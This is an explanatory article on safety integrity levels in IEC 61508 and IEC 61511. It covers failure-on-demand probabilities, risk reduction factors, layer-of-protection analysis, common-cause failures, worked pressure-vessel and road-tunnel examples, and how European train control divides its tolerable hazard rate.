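# Safety integrity levels and the allocation of risk reduction across safeguards

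## What a safety integrity level measures

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands of required reliability for a safety function. A safety function is an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard threatens. SIL 1 is the least demanding band and SIL 4 is the most demanding. Engineers use these levels in refineries, on railways and around factory machinery. IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out the general rules for them.

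To set a safety integrity level (SIL), a company or regulator first decides how often it can tolerate a given accident. Engineers then estimate how often the accident would happen with the plant's existing safeguards. They assign the remaining risk reduction to a safety function as a target failure probability, which determines the SIL. Developers of advanced AI models also layer safeguards, such as training, monitoring and access controls. Whether anyone could divide a required reliability among them in the same way depends on the assumptions behind the industrial calculation.

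### The shutdown valve

An emergency shutdown valve on a pipe that carries gas into a processing plant can stand open for years without being needed. If a fault upstream pushes the pressure towards the equipment's limit, sensors detect the rise, a controller cuts power to the valve, and a spring closes it. Designers prefer to close the valve by cutting power rather than switching it on, because a blackout then closes it too. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, calls this "de-energize-to-trip".

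The hazard is the gas under pressure. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The pressure rise is a demand, an event that requires the safety function to act. The safety function is the whole action, from the sensors to the closed valve, and the SIL applies to all of it. Manufacturers sell valves and controllers with SIL certificates, but a certified valve can't protect anyone if the sensor is placed where it misses the pressure rise.

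The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of workshop slides from a cross-industry group, breaks down shutdown valve failures based on OREDA, a reliability database. Failure to close makes up 32% of them, leakage through the valve 15% and closing too slowly 11%. If the valve never moves, these failures can go unnoticed until operators run a proof test (a periodic test meant to reveal them) or until a demand arrives and the gas keeps flowing.

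The probability that a safety function fails on demand is lowest just after a test and climbs until the next one. Engineers use its average over time, called the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg).

The same slides give the example of a pressure protection function with three pressure transmitters, of which two must agree, a duplicated processor, and two valves in line, either of which can stop the flow. The function fails if the sensors, the logic or the valves fail, and because the probabilities of these failures are small, they can be added, giving a total of 0.00129. The valves account for 0.00105 of this, about four fifths, and the logic for only 0.0000019. The figure for the logic deserves some suspicion because it covers worn-out and broken electronic parts but not mistakes in the program that runs on them.

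The reciprocal of PFDavg is the risk reduction factor (RRF), the number by which the safeguard divides the accident frequency. In the example it is 777. Lundteigen describes a function with a PFDavg of 0.005, and so an RRF of 200, which fails at most once in 200 demands. If a demand occurs once a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years.

### Two tables, and why one is not enough

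IEC 61508 divides failure probabilities into bands a factor of ten wide. It has one set of bands for functions that act rarely and another for functions that act often or all the time.

| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | Low demand: RRF | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10^-9 to below 10^-8 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10^-8 to below 10^-7 |
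| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10^-7 to below 10^-6 |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10^-6 to below 10^-5 |

A safety function operates in low-demand mode if demands on it occur less than about once a year, and in high-demand mode if they occur more often. Continuous mode covers functions that run as part of normal operation, as many railway signalling functions do.

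Functions that face frequent demands need the second measure, the failure rate per hour, because for them a probability of failure per demand is misleading. The valve assembly in the 61508 Association's example suffers 2.1 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, or one in about 54 years. A single assembly of this kind, tested once a year, has a PFDavg of a little over 0.009. With one demand every ten years, multiplying the demand rate by the PFDavg gives a plausible result of roughly one accident in a thousand years. With a hundred demands a year, the same multiplication gives nearly one accident a year, which cannot be right for a valve that fails about once in 54 years. When demands come every few days, a failed valve causes an accident at the next demand, long before the yearly test, and someone then repairs it. The accident rate is therefore close to the valve's failure rate,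 however many further demands arrive.

An early draft of the standard shows how the exponents in the two columns are related. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), a paper by an official of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), prints a table in which the second column counts dangerous failures per year and has the same figures as the first. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing the draft's second column by roughly ten thousand gives the present one. At one demand a year, the two measures therefore allow about the same accident rate.

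A function with a PFDavg above 0.1 does not qualify for a SIL. The 1995 draft allowed no one to claim a figure below 0.00001 for a single electronic safety system, and Lundteigen treats a target below that limit as a sign that the plant needs a redesign. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and operate a function to that standard. Lundteigen explains that railway signalling has many SIL 4 functions because railways have few other systems that could provide part of the risk reduction.

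### The multiplication rule

Most plants can hand it to something else. If the shutdown function fails, a relief valve may still vent the gas. A safeguard of this sort counts as a protection layer if it works independently of the event that started the trouble and of the other safeguards that the analysis credits. The basic relation is then:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × … × PFD of layer n

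Each layer faces only the demands that the layer before it failed to stop. Suppose a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands is added to Lundteigen's function, which fails once in 200. With one demand a year, both fail together once in 20,000 years. The great attraction of the method is that two ordinary devices can make an accident very rare.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards or components from a single cause. Suppose that on one demand in every thousand, a hard frost has frozen both the sensing line of the shutdown function and the relief valve. Each device alone can still have the failure probability stated on its data sheet. But the accident now happens at least once in about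 1,000 years, twenty times as often as the product would give, and protecting either device better against causes other than frost barely changes that rate. Engineers use a beta factor to quantify the common-cause share of failures in redundant components.

The initiating event has to be independent as well. If the plant's ordinary control system and its shutdown function read the same pressure sensor, a sensor stuck at a low value can both cause a pressure rise and prevent the shutdown function from detecting it. The shutdown function's probability of failure on that demand is 1, whatever its average probability of failure.

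Successive SILs differ by a factor of ten in failure probability, so multiplying the failure probabilities of two functions amounts to adding their levels. A SIL 1 function and a SIL 2 function in parallel would together reach SIL 3 if they failed independently. As Brazendale reports, the 1995 draft of the standard already let designers add the levels of two electrical or electronic protection systems only under certain conditions. The systems had to be functionally diverse, which generally meant that they measured different quantities and acted on different ones. They had to use different technologies, be physically separate, and share no parts or services whose failure might disable both. Any common support system had to fail mostly in the safe direction. Operation, maintenance and testing had to follow separate procedures. A designer who could not meet all these conditions had to show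 by analysis that the probability of a dependent failure was far below the target.

This list is hard to satisfy in a plant with one maintenance crew, and the condition on procedures is probably the easiest to overlook. Two valves from different makers on different pipes can still fail for the same reason if the same technician recalibrates both from the same wrong instruction sheet.

### Failures without a rate

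A random failure, such as a worn spring, comes from physical wear or chance, and engineers can estimate its rate by observing enough springs over enough years. A systematic failure, such as one caused by a wrong instruction sheet, comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or a procedure, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces an extract from the technical report ISO/TR 12489, which states that a systematic failure happens with probability 1 once those conditions hold.

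Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The software of its inertial reference system, reused from the Ariane 4, tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer. The number was too large, and the unit shut down. The standby unit had identical hardware and software and had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer mistook diagnostic data for flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. No part had worn out. A reliability calculation based on component failure rates would have attributed a large reduction in risk to the standby unit, although it gave no protection against this fault.

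Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Carrone concludes that no method restricted to random failures can yield the reliability of a system that contains software. Software failure still has a probability in the sense that nobody knows when an input that causes it will occur, but one cannot estimate that probability from the failure records of valves and transmitters.

Early evidence on how often specification errors cause failures is only suggestive. Brazendale cites an HSE analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which most failures seemed to have their root cause in an inadequate specification. He says the sample is too small to be statistically significant, but points to software studies with similar results. If the pattern is even roughly right, a PFDavg calculated from hardware data leaves out the cause of most failures.

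PFDavg omits some kinds of failure and rests on uncertain data, as Lundteigen explains, and it gives an engineer little guidance on how to lay out the hardware or write the program. The standard therefore also uses the SIL to set how much redundancy the hardware must have and how strict the requirements for development must be, including those for programming methods, support tools and staff competence.

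In the 1995 draft, the requirements became stricter as the SIL rose. For a component with predictable failure modes and good failure data, SIL 1 required only that the proof test find the hidden dangerous faults. For a microprocessor at SIL 3, the system had to keep performing its function with one fault present, or with two if the component lacked thorough self-diagnosis. SIL 4 required both tolerance of two faults and thorough self-diagnosis. A theoretical prediction was not sufficient evidence for SIL 3 or 4; the components also needed a history of wide use in similar conditions, with relevant failure data.

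A design team that calculates a PFDavg of 0.0005 has met one requirement of SIL 3 but may still miss the level if the hardware lacks redundancy or the team wrote the software to the rules for SIL 1. Strict development methods plausibly lead to fewer mistakes, but critics have long disputed the assumption that they produce software that fails as rarely as the band requires.

### The standards and their editions

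Until the 1980s, the logic in safety systems consisted mostly of electromechanical relays, which engineers could inspect and understand. When programmable controllers became available, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. According to Lundteigen, they worried that software was harder to verify, that its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition exposed them, and that people could change it too easily. The HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines for programmable electronic systems in 1987. Responses to the guidelines showed demand for a general standard, and an IEC group began drafting one under the number 1508.

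The IEC published IEC 61508 in 1998. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and its main users are equipment manufacturers. A companion standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, is for companies that build and run refineries and chemical plants. Its first edition came out in 2003, and Wolters Kluwer (2017) describes it as virtually identical to ISA S84, an American standard from 1996.

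The second edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) replaced the first in April 2010 and is still in force in late 2026. For the process industry, the current text is the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment to its first part. The package that IEC (2026) sells as "IEC 61511:2026" bundles the existing parts and is not a new edition.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close, though the catalogue entry for its first part, IEC (2026), still lists it as in development. Voting on the final text of that part closes on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition has clearer rules on how independent the people who check a safety system must be from those who build it, and it distinguishes more sharply between the SIL a function needs and the quality of the development work behind it. The sixth part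 adds new methods for estimating common-cause failure in electronics, according to IEC (2026). The scope now mentions artificial intelligence as a class of software technology, but mostly by referring to outside guidance. The draft that national committees voted on in 2025, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still has one table of target failure measures for low demand and another for high demand and continuous operation.

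## How a pressure vessel's safety function gets its target

A steel vessel holds gas under pressure, and a control loop with a pressure sensor, a controller and a control valve keeps that pressure steady. If the loop fails in a way that lets gas keep flowing in, the pressure climbs until the vessel could burst. The plant already has an alarm that calls an operator and a relief valve that vents gas. The company has to decide whether to add a shutdown function and how reliable to make it. The numbers for this vessel are illustrative.

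Engineers often find such a scenario in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant one section at a time and asks what would happen if the pressure, temperature or flow went too high or too low. Many companies then quantify the answer with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which applies the multiplication rule to one cause and one accident at a time.

### From the control fault to a target

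Suppose that a control fault over-pressurises the vessel 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The operator fails to act on the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Without a shutdown function, the frequency of the accident is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-4 a year

That is once in 5,000 years. The company has already set the tolerable frequency for this accident at 10^-6 a year, once in a million years. The shutdown function has to close the gap, so its target is the tolerable frequency divided by the frequency without it:

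PFDavg = 10^-6 / (2 × 10^-4) = 0.005

This is an RRF of 200, which lies in the SIL 2 band.

The target limits how long the maintenance crew can wait between proof tests. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the approximation PFD = λτ/2 for a single component whose dangerous failures stay hidden until a proof test, where λ is the rate of those failures and τ is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a component that fails between two tests stays failed, on average, for half the interval. The valve assembly described earlier has 2.1 such failures per million hours. To keep the function's PFD below 0.005, the crew would have to test the assembly about every six and a half months, even if the sensor and the controller never failed.

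The specification for this function has to state the required RRF as well as the SIL. A supplier who receives an order for "SIL 2" can deliver a function with an RRF barely above 100, and the accident frequency is then almost 2 × 10^-6 a year, about twice what the company tolerates. Some methods of setting the SIL make it easy to leave out the RRF. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, a set of slides by Goteti (2020), an engineer at the equipment maker Honeywell, includes a risk graph, a chart on which engineers pick a severity, the chance that people are present, their chance of escape and the frequency of the event, and read off a SIL. In the slides' example, one death, people present 90% of the time, no chance of escape and one event in ten years lead to SIL 2, with no RRF given.

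The initial estimate of 0.2 demands a year needs as much care as the target calculated from it. In its 2003 guidelines for applying IEC 61511, since replaced by the 2016 edition, IEC tells engineers to look for demands during start-up, shutdown and manual operation, and from maintenance errors and the loss of services such as cooling water or power. All causes of the same burst count towards the same tolerable frequency. If a loss of cooling over-pressurised the vessel another 0.1 times a year and the same safeguards applied, the target would rise to RRF 300. Alijagic (2025) warns in *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* that LOPA considers causes one at a time and may overlook some, which would leave the target too low.

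Engineers can also change the target by redefining the accident. If the tolerable frequency applies to a death rather than a burst, and someone is near the vessel only a tenth of the time, the target falls to RRF 20, which is SIL 1. The guidelines allow credit for the time nobody is nearby, except for hazards that arise only at start-up, when staff are always present. According to the guidelines, a developing fault can also draw people towards the equipment to investigate. At this vessel, someone might go there in response to the alarm.

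### A pressure sensor with two jobs

Now let the alarm take its reading from the control loop's own pressure sensor. A sensor stuck at a low value then both raises the pressure and keeps the alarm silent. The alarm's credit goes, and the calculation becomes:

0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-3 accidents a year

PFDavg = 10^-6 / (2 × 10^-3) = 0.0005

The target is now RRF 2,000, which is SIL 3. The shutdown function has not changed, but it now has to be ten times as reliable. A single valve assembly of the kind above would need a test every 20 days. Even the 61508 Association's example function, which has an RRF of 777 and would easily have met the original target, falls well short of the new one. The development rules for SIL 3 also apply.

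Removing the whole credit is slightly too conservative, because the alarm still sounds if the control valve jams open while the sensor reads correctly. If one control fault in three lies in the sensor, the alarm fails in all of those cases and in a tenth of the others, or 40% of the time overall, and the target is RRF 800. Engineers can justify such a figure with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and shows the combinations of failures that could cause it. But they need to know how control faults divide between sensors and valves, and few plants have reliable figures for a single vessel.

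| Alarm arrangement | Accidents a year without the shutdown function | Required RRF | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensor | 2 × 10^-4 | 200 | 2 |
| Shared sensor, a third of control faults in the sensor | 8 × 10^-4 | 800 | 2 |
| Shared sensor, no credit | 2 × 10^-3 | 2,000 | 3 |

The guidelines let a company credit an alarm with reducing demands on the safety function only if the alarm's sensor is not part of the safety function or of any control loop whose failure would cause such a demand. For this vessel, the cheapest remedy is probably to give the alarm its own pressure sensor, which costs far less than moving the shutdown function from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

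A second sensor may not be enough. If the operator can stop the gas only by closing the control valve, and that valve has jammed, a working alarm does not help. The guidelines give the example of a faulty flow control loop, with a separate pressure control loop as the safeguard. The pressure loop gets credit only if it has its own transmitter, controller and device to act on, such as a vent valve to the flare.

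### Rules for crediting a safeguard

Under IEC 61511, a company can count a safeguard as a protection layer only if the safeguard is independent, specific to the hazard, dependable and auditable.

A safeguard is specific if its designers meant it to stop a particular accident and it can do so in time. The guidelines describe an attempt to reach an RRF of 1,000 against overpressure by combining a SIL 2 function that measures pressure with a SIL 1 function that measures liquid level. Although the two SILs add up correctly, the pressure may already have passed the vessel's limit by the time the liquid-level sensor reacts.

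A safeguard is dependable if the company can support the failure probability it claims, for example with a reliability analysis or operating records. For an alarm to count as dependable, the operator needs a written description of the right response, training, and enough time to carry it out. An operator failure probability of 1 in 10 is conventional, and Goteti lists it among typical credits. The same list gives people working under stress a failure probability of 0.5 to 1. If the operator of the example vessel failed half the time, the shutdown function would need an RRF of 1,000.

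A safeguard is auditable if people can test and inspect it, with records to show whether it still performs as the analysis assumed. Under the guidelines, companies should periodically compare actual failure and demand rates with the original assumptions. If the vessel's control loop fails 0.4 times a year rather than the assumed 0.2, the shutdown function's target doubles to RRF 400, even though the function itself has not changed.

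The ordinary control system can both cause an accident and protect against one, and IEC 61511 limits what a company can claim for it in each role. As a safeguard, it can be credited with a risk reduction of no more than 10 unless the company builds and maintains it to the rules for safety systems. Even for that credit, the company must control who can access the system and change its settings. As a cause, its claimed dangerous failure rate can't be below 10^-5 per hour, or about once in 11 years. A lower rate would fall in the range the standard reserves for functions with a SIL, and the company would be claiming that reliability without having done the work the standard requires for it. The illustrative vessel's control loop has a failure rate of once in five years, which is well within the limit.

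The same limit applies to alarms. A company that wants to claim a risk reduction factor above 10 for an alarm has to apply the standard to the entire chain, including the sensor, how the alarm appears to the operator, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. It would be hard to prove that a person meets a failure target of 1 in 100, so most analyses limit the factor to 10.

If the vessel had no relief valve, perhaps because the flare could not take the flow, the shutdown function would need an RRF of 20,000, which falls in SIL 4. A reliability calculation might show that enough redundant hardware achieves this, but the guidelines stress that SIL 4 is difficult to achieve in the process industry and suggest several independent systems of lower integrity instead. They also apply the 0.00001 limit from the 1995 draft of IEC 61508 to any single function, because they presume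 that systematic and common-cause failures will limit real performance whatever the hardware figures show.

Splitting the task between two systems raises the problem of independence again. The guidelines take a system with a PFDavg of 0.000305, which gives an RRF of about 3,300. The RRFs of two such systems can't simply be multiplied to give more than 10 million, because the systems would use similar technology and share a specification and maintenance staff. A plain relay system with a single switch and a single valve is a better second system because it has less in common with the first, even though its RRF is only about 130. The combined RRF is then 430,000 in theory and somewhat less in practice.

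In *when all you eggs are bpcs and sis protection layers*, the process safety firm Kenexis describes how designers try to avoid SIL 4, and even SIL 3, by dividing the required risk reduction among the control system, the safety system and hardwired shutdowns. The paper says the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires extra scrutiny whenever instruments must reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, however the designer divides that reduction.

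Even layers with no shared cause of failure can fail together more often than the product of their average failure probabilities. If a crew tests the relief valve and the shutdown function on the same day, both are least reliable just before the next test. When two failure probabilities rise together in a straight line from zero, the average of their product is 4/3 of the product of their averages. On this assumption, the illustrative vessel would burst 1.33 × 10^-6 times a year, a third more often than the company tolerates. Testing the two at different times reduces the effect. In the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-3, the part of the standard on setting SILs, an annex on multiple safety systems covers correction factors for simultaneous tests and the benefit of staggering them.

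### Two published examples

Annex B of IEC 61511-3 works through an example of a pressurised vessel that already has safety systems. It starts with a safety target and the results of a HAZOP, then uses a fault tree to find how often the vessel would be over-pressurised. An event tree shows the possible outcomes of overpressure, depending on whether each safeguard works or fails. Annex B then identifies the outcomes that miss the target and considers other protection layers before adding a SIL 2 safety function. The 2003 edition also included a diagram of the vessel with a redundant protection layer, but the 2016 edition omits the diagram.

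A shorter calculation gives the illustrative vessel the same safety integrity level. It multiplies along a single sequence of events to get one accident frequency, whereas the event tree also tracks the outcomes when a safeguard works. Those outcomes matter for a relief valve, which releases gas even when it works.

Goteti gives a comparable case with figures that anyone can check. A vessel normally runs at 3 bar and can withstand 5. Its pressure controller fails once in ten years, a relief valve set at 4 bar fails once in 100 demands, and the tolerable frequency for a single death is 10^-5 a year. The analysis assumes that gas from a ruptured vessel always ignites. With the relief valve alone, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, which leaves a gap of 100. A shutdown function with its own pressure transmitter closes a separate valve at 3.75 bar, and the result is:

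0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 10^-5 a year

The arithmetic is right, but the design has no margin. The slides specify the function as "SIL2 reliable with RRF 100", which means a PFDavg of exactly 0.01. IEC 61508 puts that value in SIL 1, because SIL 2 requires a PFDavg below 0.01.

The team in this example also proposed a high-pressure alarm at 3.5 bar, but the alarm does not appear in the calculation. Goteti gives no reason, but the alarm would not qualify under the crediting rules because the team put it in the same pressure controller whose failure starts the accident. If the analysis had credited the alarm with a factor of 10, the shutdown function would have needed an RRF of only 10, and the plant's actual accident rate could have been ten times the rate on its data sheet.

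### Dividing the total among the layers

The example vessel needs a total risk reduction factor (RRF) of 200,000 to go from one control fault in five years to one accident in a million years. The alarm supplies a factor of 10, the relief valve 100 and the shutdown function 200. Any three factors with the same product would give the same total, so the split is a design choice.

Companies usually set the target for a pressure vessel's safety function by habit and good practice. According to the guidelines, they start with what they have found practicable and with established industry codes, and often turn to instruments only where a safer process design or a relief valve would be inadequate. A company that prefers instruments to a relief valve needs reasons it can defend if the regulator challenges them.

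Alijagic, of the testing company TÜV SÜD, treats the split of risk reduction between two layers as an optimisation problem. One equation cannot determine two unknown risk reduction factors (RRFs), so the method also requires the lowest total cost, using the sum of the RRFs as a proxy for cost. If the layers are independent and the loss is negligible whenever either works, the sum is lowest when the two RRFs are equal.

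For the illustrative vessel with a working alarm, the relief valve and the shutdown function must provide a combined RRF of 20,000. An equal split gives each an RRF of 141, for a sum of 283. This is barely less than the sum of 300 from the original split of 100 and 200, so there is almost nothing to gain. Without credit for the alarm, the two must provide a combined RRF of 200,000. An equal split then gives each an RRF of 447 and returns the shutdown function to SIL 2. But a relief valve is usually credited with an RRF of only 100, and a unit of risk reduction may not cost the same in a spring-loaded valve as in an electronic function.

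The assumption about cost is more plausible in Alijagic's own setting, where one controller runs both functions. The first function responds to a gas leak by isolating the equipment and switching off anything electrical that could ignite the gas. If it fails and the gas catches fire, the second releases the remaining pressure and starts the firewater pumps. Suppose the loss is l when only the second function works, measured as a fraction of the loss when both fail. For independent layers, the relation is:

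1/RRF_total = l/RRF_1 + (1 − l)/(RRF_1 × RRF_2)

If a fire still does a quarter of the full damage when the second function controls it, the total RRF cannot exceed four times the first function's RRF, however reliable the firewater pumps are.

The shared controller also limits the total RRF to the reciprocal of its own failure probability, because a dangerous failure there disables both functions. If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands, any combination of functions running through it can provide an RRF of at most 1,000, but the vessel needs 2,000 without its alarm.

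Designers therefore have to subtract the controller's share of the allowed failure probability before they divide the rest between the functions, and one of Alijagic's examples appears to get this wrong. A controller with a failure probability of 0.0001 serves two functions that must reach a total RRF of 8,000, and the paper gives 100 as the minimum RRF for each. Two such functions fail together, for reasons other than the controller, on about one demand in 10,000. The controller's failures roughly double that rate, so the total RRF is only about 4,800. To reach 8,000, each function would need an RRF of a little over 200.

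### Safeguards that limit the harm

The firewater pumps make an accident less severe but don't prevent it. Jahanian calls functions of this kind mitigation functions, and those that make an accident rarer preventive functions. A preventive function either stops the event or fails to, but a mitigation function can partly succeed, and a single PFD can distinguish only two outcomes. Setting a target for a ventilation damper with many louvres, for instance, requires first deciding how many must open for the damper to count as working. Jahanian uses 60% as an example.

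A PFD also doesn't measure whether the equipment is effective once it starts. A fire crew whose pumps all work may still arrive too late. Jahanian cites a technical report from ISA, the American standards body, that rates a fire and gas system by its detector coverage and the effectiveness of its response as well as its PFD. The same report rejects LOPA for such systems, partly because LOPA needs a clear success or failure and partly because the layers are often not independent. Alijagic reports that the IEC acknowledged in 2020, in a fourth part of IEC 61511, that the existing methods give no guidance on designing mitigation layers.

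Jahanian's alternative starts from the parts that the functions share. The worked example is a fire in a six-kilometre twin road tunnel, with figures altered to protect the client. Fires occur 0.7 times a year. Five functions respond: automatic and manual fire suppression, automatic and manual smoke extraction, and evacuation. They depend on ten subsystems, including the heat detectors, the fans, the plant control system, the human operator and the drivers. Each subsystem either works or doesn't, so the tunnel has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states.

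The frequency of each state is the fire frequency multiplied by the probability that each subsystem is in the condition the state requires. Logical rules then assign each state to a consequence class. If smoke extraction and evacuation both fail, the outcome is catastrophic. The company tolerates catastrophic outcomes up to 0.001 times a year and permanent injuries up to 0.01 times a year. The analyst adds up the frequencies in each class and lowers the PFD of the function under study until every class is within its limit.

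The function under study is automatic smoke extraction. With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, catastrophic fires would occur 0.024 times a year, which is 24 times the limit. With a PFD of 0.004, catastrophic fires would occur 0.000975 times a year and severe injuries 0.00834 times a year, and both rates are just acceptable. The target PFD is therefore 0.004, which falls within SIL 2.

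At the final settings, the failure probabilities of automatic extraction, manual extraction and evacuation are about 0.004, 0.10 and 0.30. Simply multiplying them together with the fire frequency would have given 0.000085 catastrophic fires a year, less than a tenth of the figure from the full calculation. Most of the difference comes from the plant control system, which all three functions need and whose failure alone accounts for more than half of the catastrophic fires.

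Jahanian's method handles shared subsystems but assumes that the subsystems fail independently. Heat from a tunnel fire could damage the detectors and the fans together, and the calculation would not include that unless the analyst added it as a separate cause.

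## How European train control divides a tolerable hazard rate

Unlike the tunnel's fans, which stand idle until a fire starts, train control works throughout a journey, so railway engineers set its target as a rate per hour. This target, the tolerable hazard rate (THR), is the highest accepted rate of a dangerous system state. It applies one step before the accident, because the line ahead may be empty when a train runs past its stopping point.

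The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the European Union's standard system for supervising trains. Trackside equipment sends each train its speed limits and the distance it may travel, either through balises, which are transponders between the rails, or by radio from a control computer called a radio block centre. The on-board equipment calculates when braking must begin and commands the brakes if the driver doesn't react.

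### The core hazard and its shares

The European Union Agency for Railways publishes the safety targets for ETCS in Subset-091, a document written by UNISIG, a consortium of signalling manufacturers. The current edition, *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), defines the core hazard as "Exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS." It allows the on-board equipment to cause this hazard at most 10^-9 times an hour, and sets the same limit for the trackside equipment in the area that one train visits on a reference journey.

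UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2009), an earlier edition, also gives the total limit for the core hazard, which is 2 × 10^-9 per hour per train. The railways chose this limit by considering what the hazard would mean for a passenger, and the safety authorities of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom approved it. At that rate, the hazard would occur about once in 57,000 years on one train running continuously, and about once in ten years across a fleet of 10,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year.

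UNISIG first divided the total equally among on-board functions, trackside functions and transmission. But the devices that send and receive messages sit either on the train or beside the track, so UNISIG then split the transmission share equally between on-board and trackside functions.

| Equipment | Own functions, per hour | Half of transmission, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board | 0.67 × 10^-9 | 0.33 × 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-9 |
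| Trackside | 0.67 × 10^-9 | 0.33 × 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-9 |

These shares add up to the total, whereas the pressure vessel's risk reduction factors were multiplied, because the vessel's safeguards back each other up while the two halves of ETCS depend on each other. If a radio block centre sends a train too high a speed limit, even on-board equipment that works perfectly will enforce the wrong limit. Each part must therefore be more reliable than the whole system, and each additional part the system depends on makes the shares smaller.

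The targets for corrupted messages are much lower than the transmission share. UNISIG allows 10^-11 dangerous corruptions an hour for the radio equipment on each side, and the same for the balise equipment. Each message carries a safety code, extra data calculated from its content, which lets the receiver reject a message that has changed on the way. A supplier can class part of its transmission equipment as "non-trusted" and rely on the code to catch errors, but must prove that no failure in that part can defeat the code.

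The limit for missed balises is much looser. The on-board equipment may fail to detect a group of balises up to 10^-7 times an hour, a hundred times its entire allowance for the core hazard. Missing a group doesn't usually endanger the train, because an earlier message normally gives the next group's expected location, and the train reacts if that group doesn't appear. UNISIG had already credited this protection when it set the limit, so a supplier can't claim it again.

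### Why the shares are fixed

A train can cross several countries in a day and meet trackside equipment that the makers of its on-board equipment have never seen. If more reliable equipment on the train could make up for less reliable equipment on the track, or the reverse, someone would have to check every pairing. Seven companies appear on the cover of the 2023 edition, including Alstom, Hitachi, Siemens and Thales. If each made one on-board and one trackside design, there would be 49 pairings to analyse. With fixed shares of the tolerable hazard rate, each company proves only that its own two designs stay within their limits. That requires 14 proofs, and no company has to show its designs to a competitor.

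A fixed limit on each subsystem's hazard rate would not be enough if makers could meet it by passing work to the other subsystem. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), the current law on train control, forbids the design of either subsystem from imposing requirements on the other beyond those in the common specification. If a trackside computer fails too often, its maker can't make up the shortfall by requiring every train to run an extra check. The regulation also standardises the functions and performance of on-board equipment, so that all trains react to the same message in the same predictable way.

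On-board equipment must meet its targets in full, but a railway may accept less reliable trackside equipment if the service as a whole stays safe with standard trains. This seems reasonable, because a railway can study the traffic on its own line, while a maker of on-board equipment can't know every line where it will be used.

Fixed shares waste some reliability. If a manufacturer achieves 10^-10 dangerous failures an hour on board, it can't transfer the unused nine tenths of its allowance to a trackside supplier that is struggling to meet its own. Alijagic's method of finding the cheapest split needs a designer who can see both functions and their costs, and this market has no such designer.

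### From a hazard rate to a SIL

The European railway standard EN 50126-2 covers the steps from a hazard to a safety integrity level (SIL), and EN 50129 covers the evidence that electronic signalling equipment meets its requirements. The railway normally identifies the hazards, estimates their consequences and sets a tolerable hazard rate (THR) for each hazard. The supplier then looks for the causes of each hazard in its design and divides the THR among the functions involved, giving each function a maximum rate of unsafe failure. That rate determines the function's SIL, according to the same hourly bands as in IEC 61508.

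*Railway applications*, a 2007 guide from the European standards body CENELEC, covers several ways to set the THR. The French principle GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die and requires that new technology not raise it noticeably. The two can give different THRs for the same line because GAMAB depends on how safe the old system was.

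For the core hazard, the ETCS shares lead to SIL 4. At 0.67 × 10^-9 per hour, they are slightly below the SIL 4 band, but there is no SIL 5, and UNISIG applies the SIL 4 process to every rate under 10^-9.

Other functions in the same cab are allowed to fail far more often. On some lines and in some operating modes, ETCS has no information about the safe speed and distance but still shows the driver the train's speed. UNISIG defines a separate "auxiliary hazard" for misleading the driver in this situation and assigns it entirely to the on-board equipment. The maximum rate is 7.4 × 10^-7 per hour for showing a false train speed, which falls in the SIL 2 band, and 10^-4 per hour for failing to show a warning, which is too high for any SIL.

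The European Commission's regulation applies 10^-9 only to random failures. For systematic failures, EN 50129 relies on the development methods that go with the SIL.

Subset-091 also divides the tolerable hazard rate only among large blocks of equipment. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022), an association of railways, points out that EN 50129 requires further analysis of hazard causes and safety targets once the system's design is known. Each supplier must therefore divide its share among its computers, sensors and displays.

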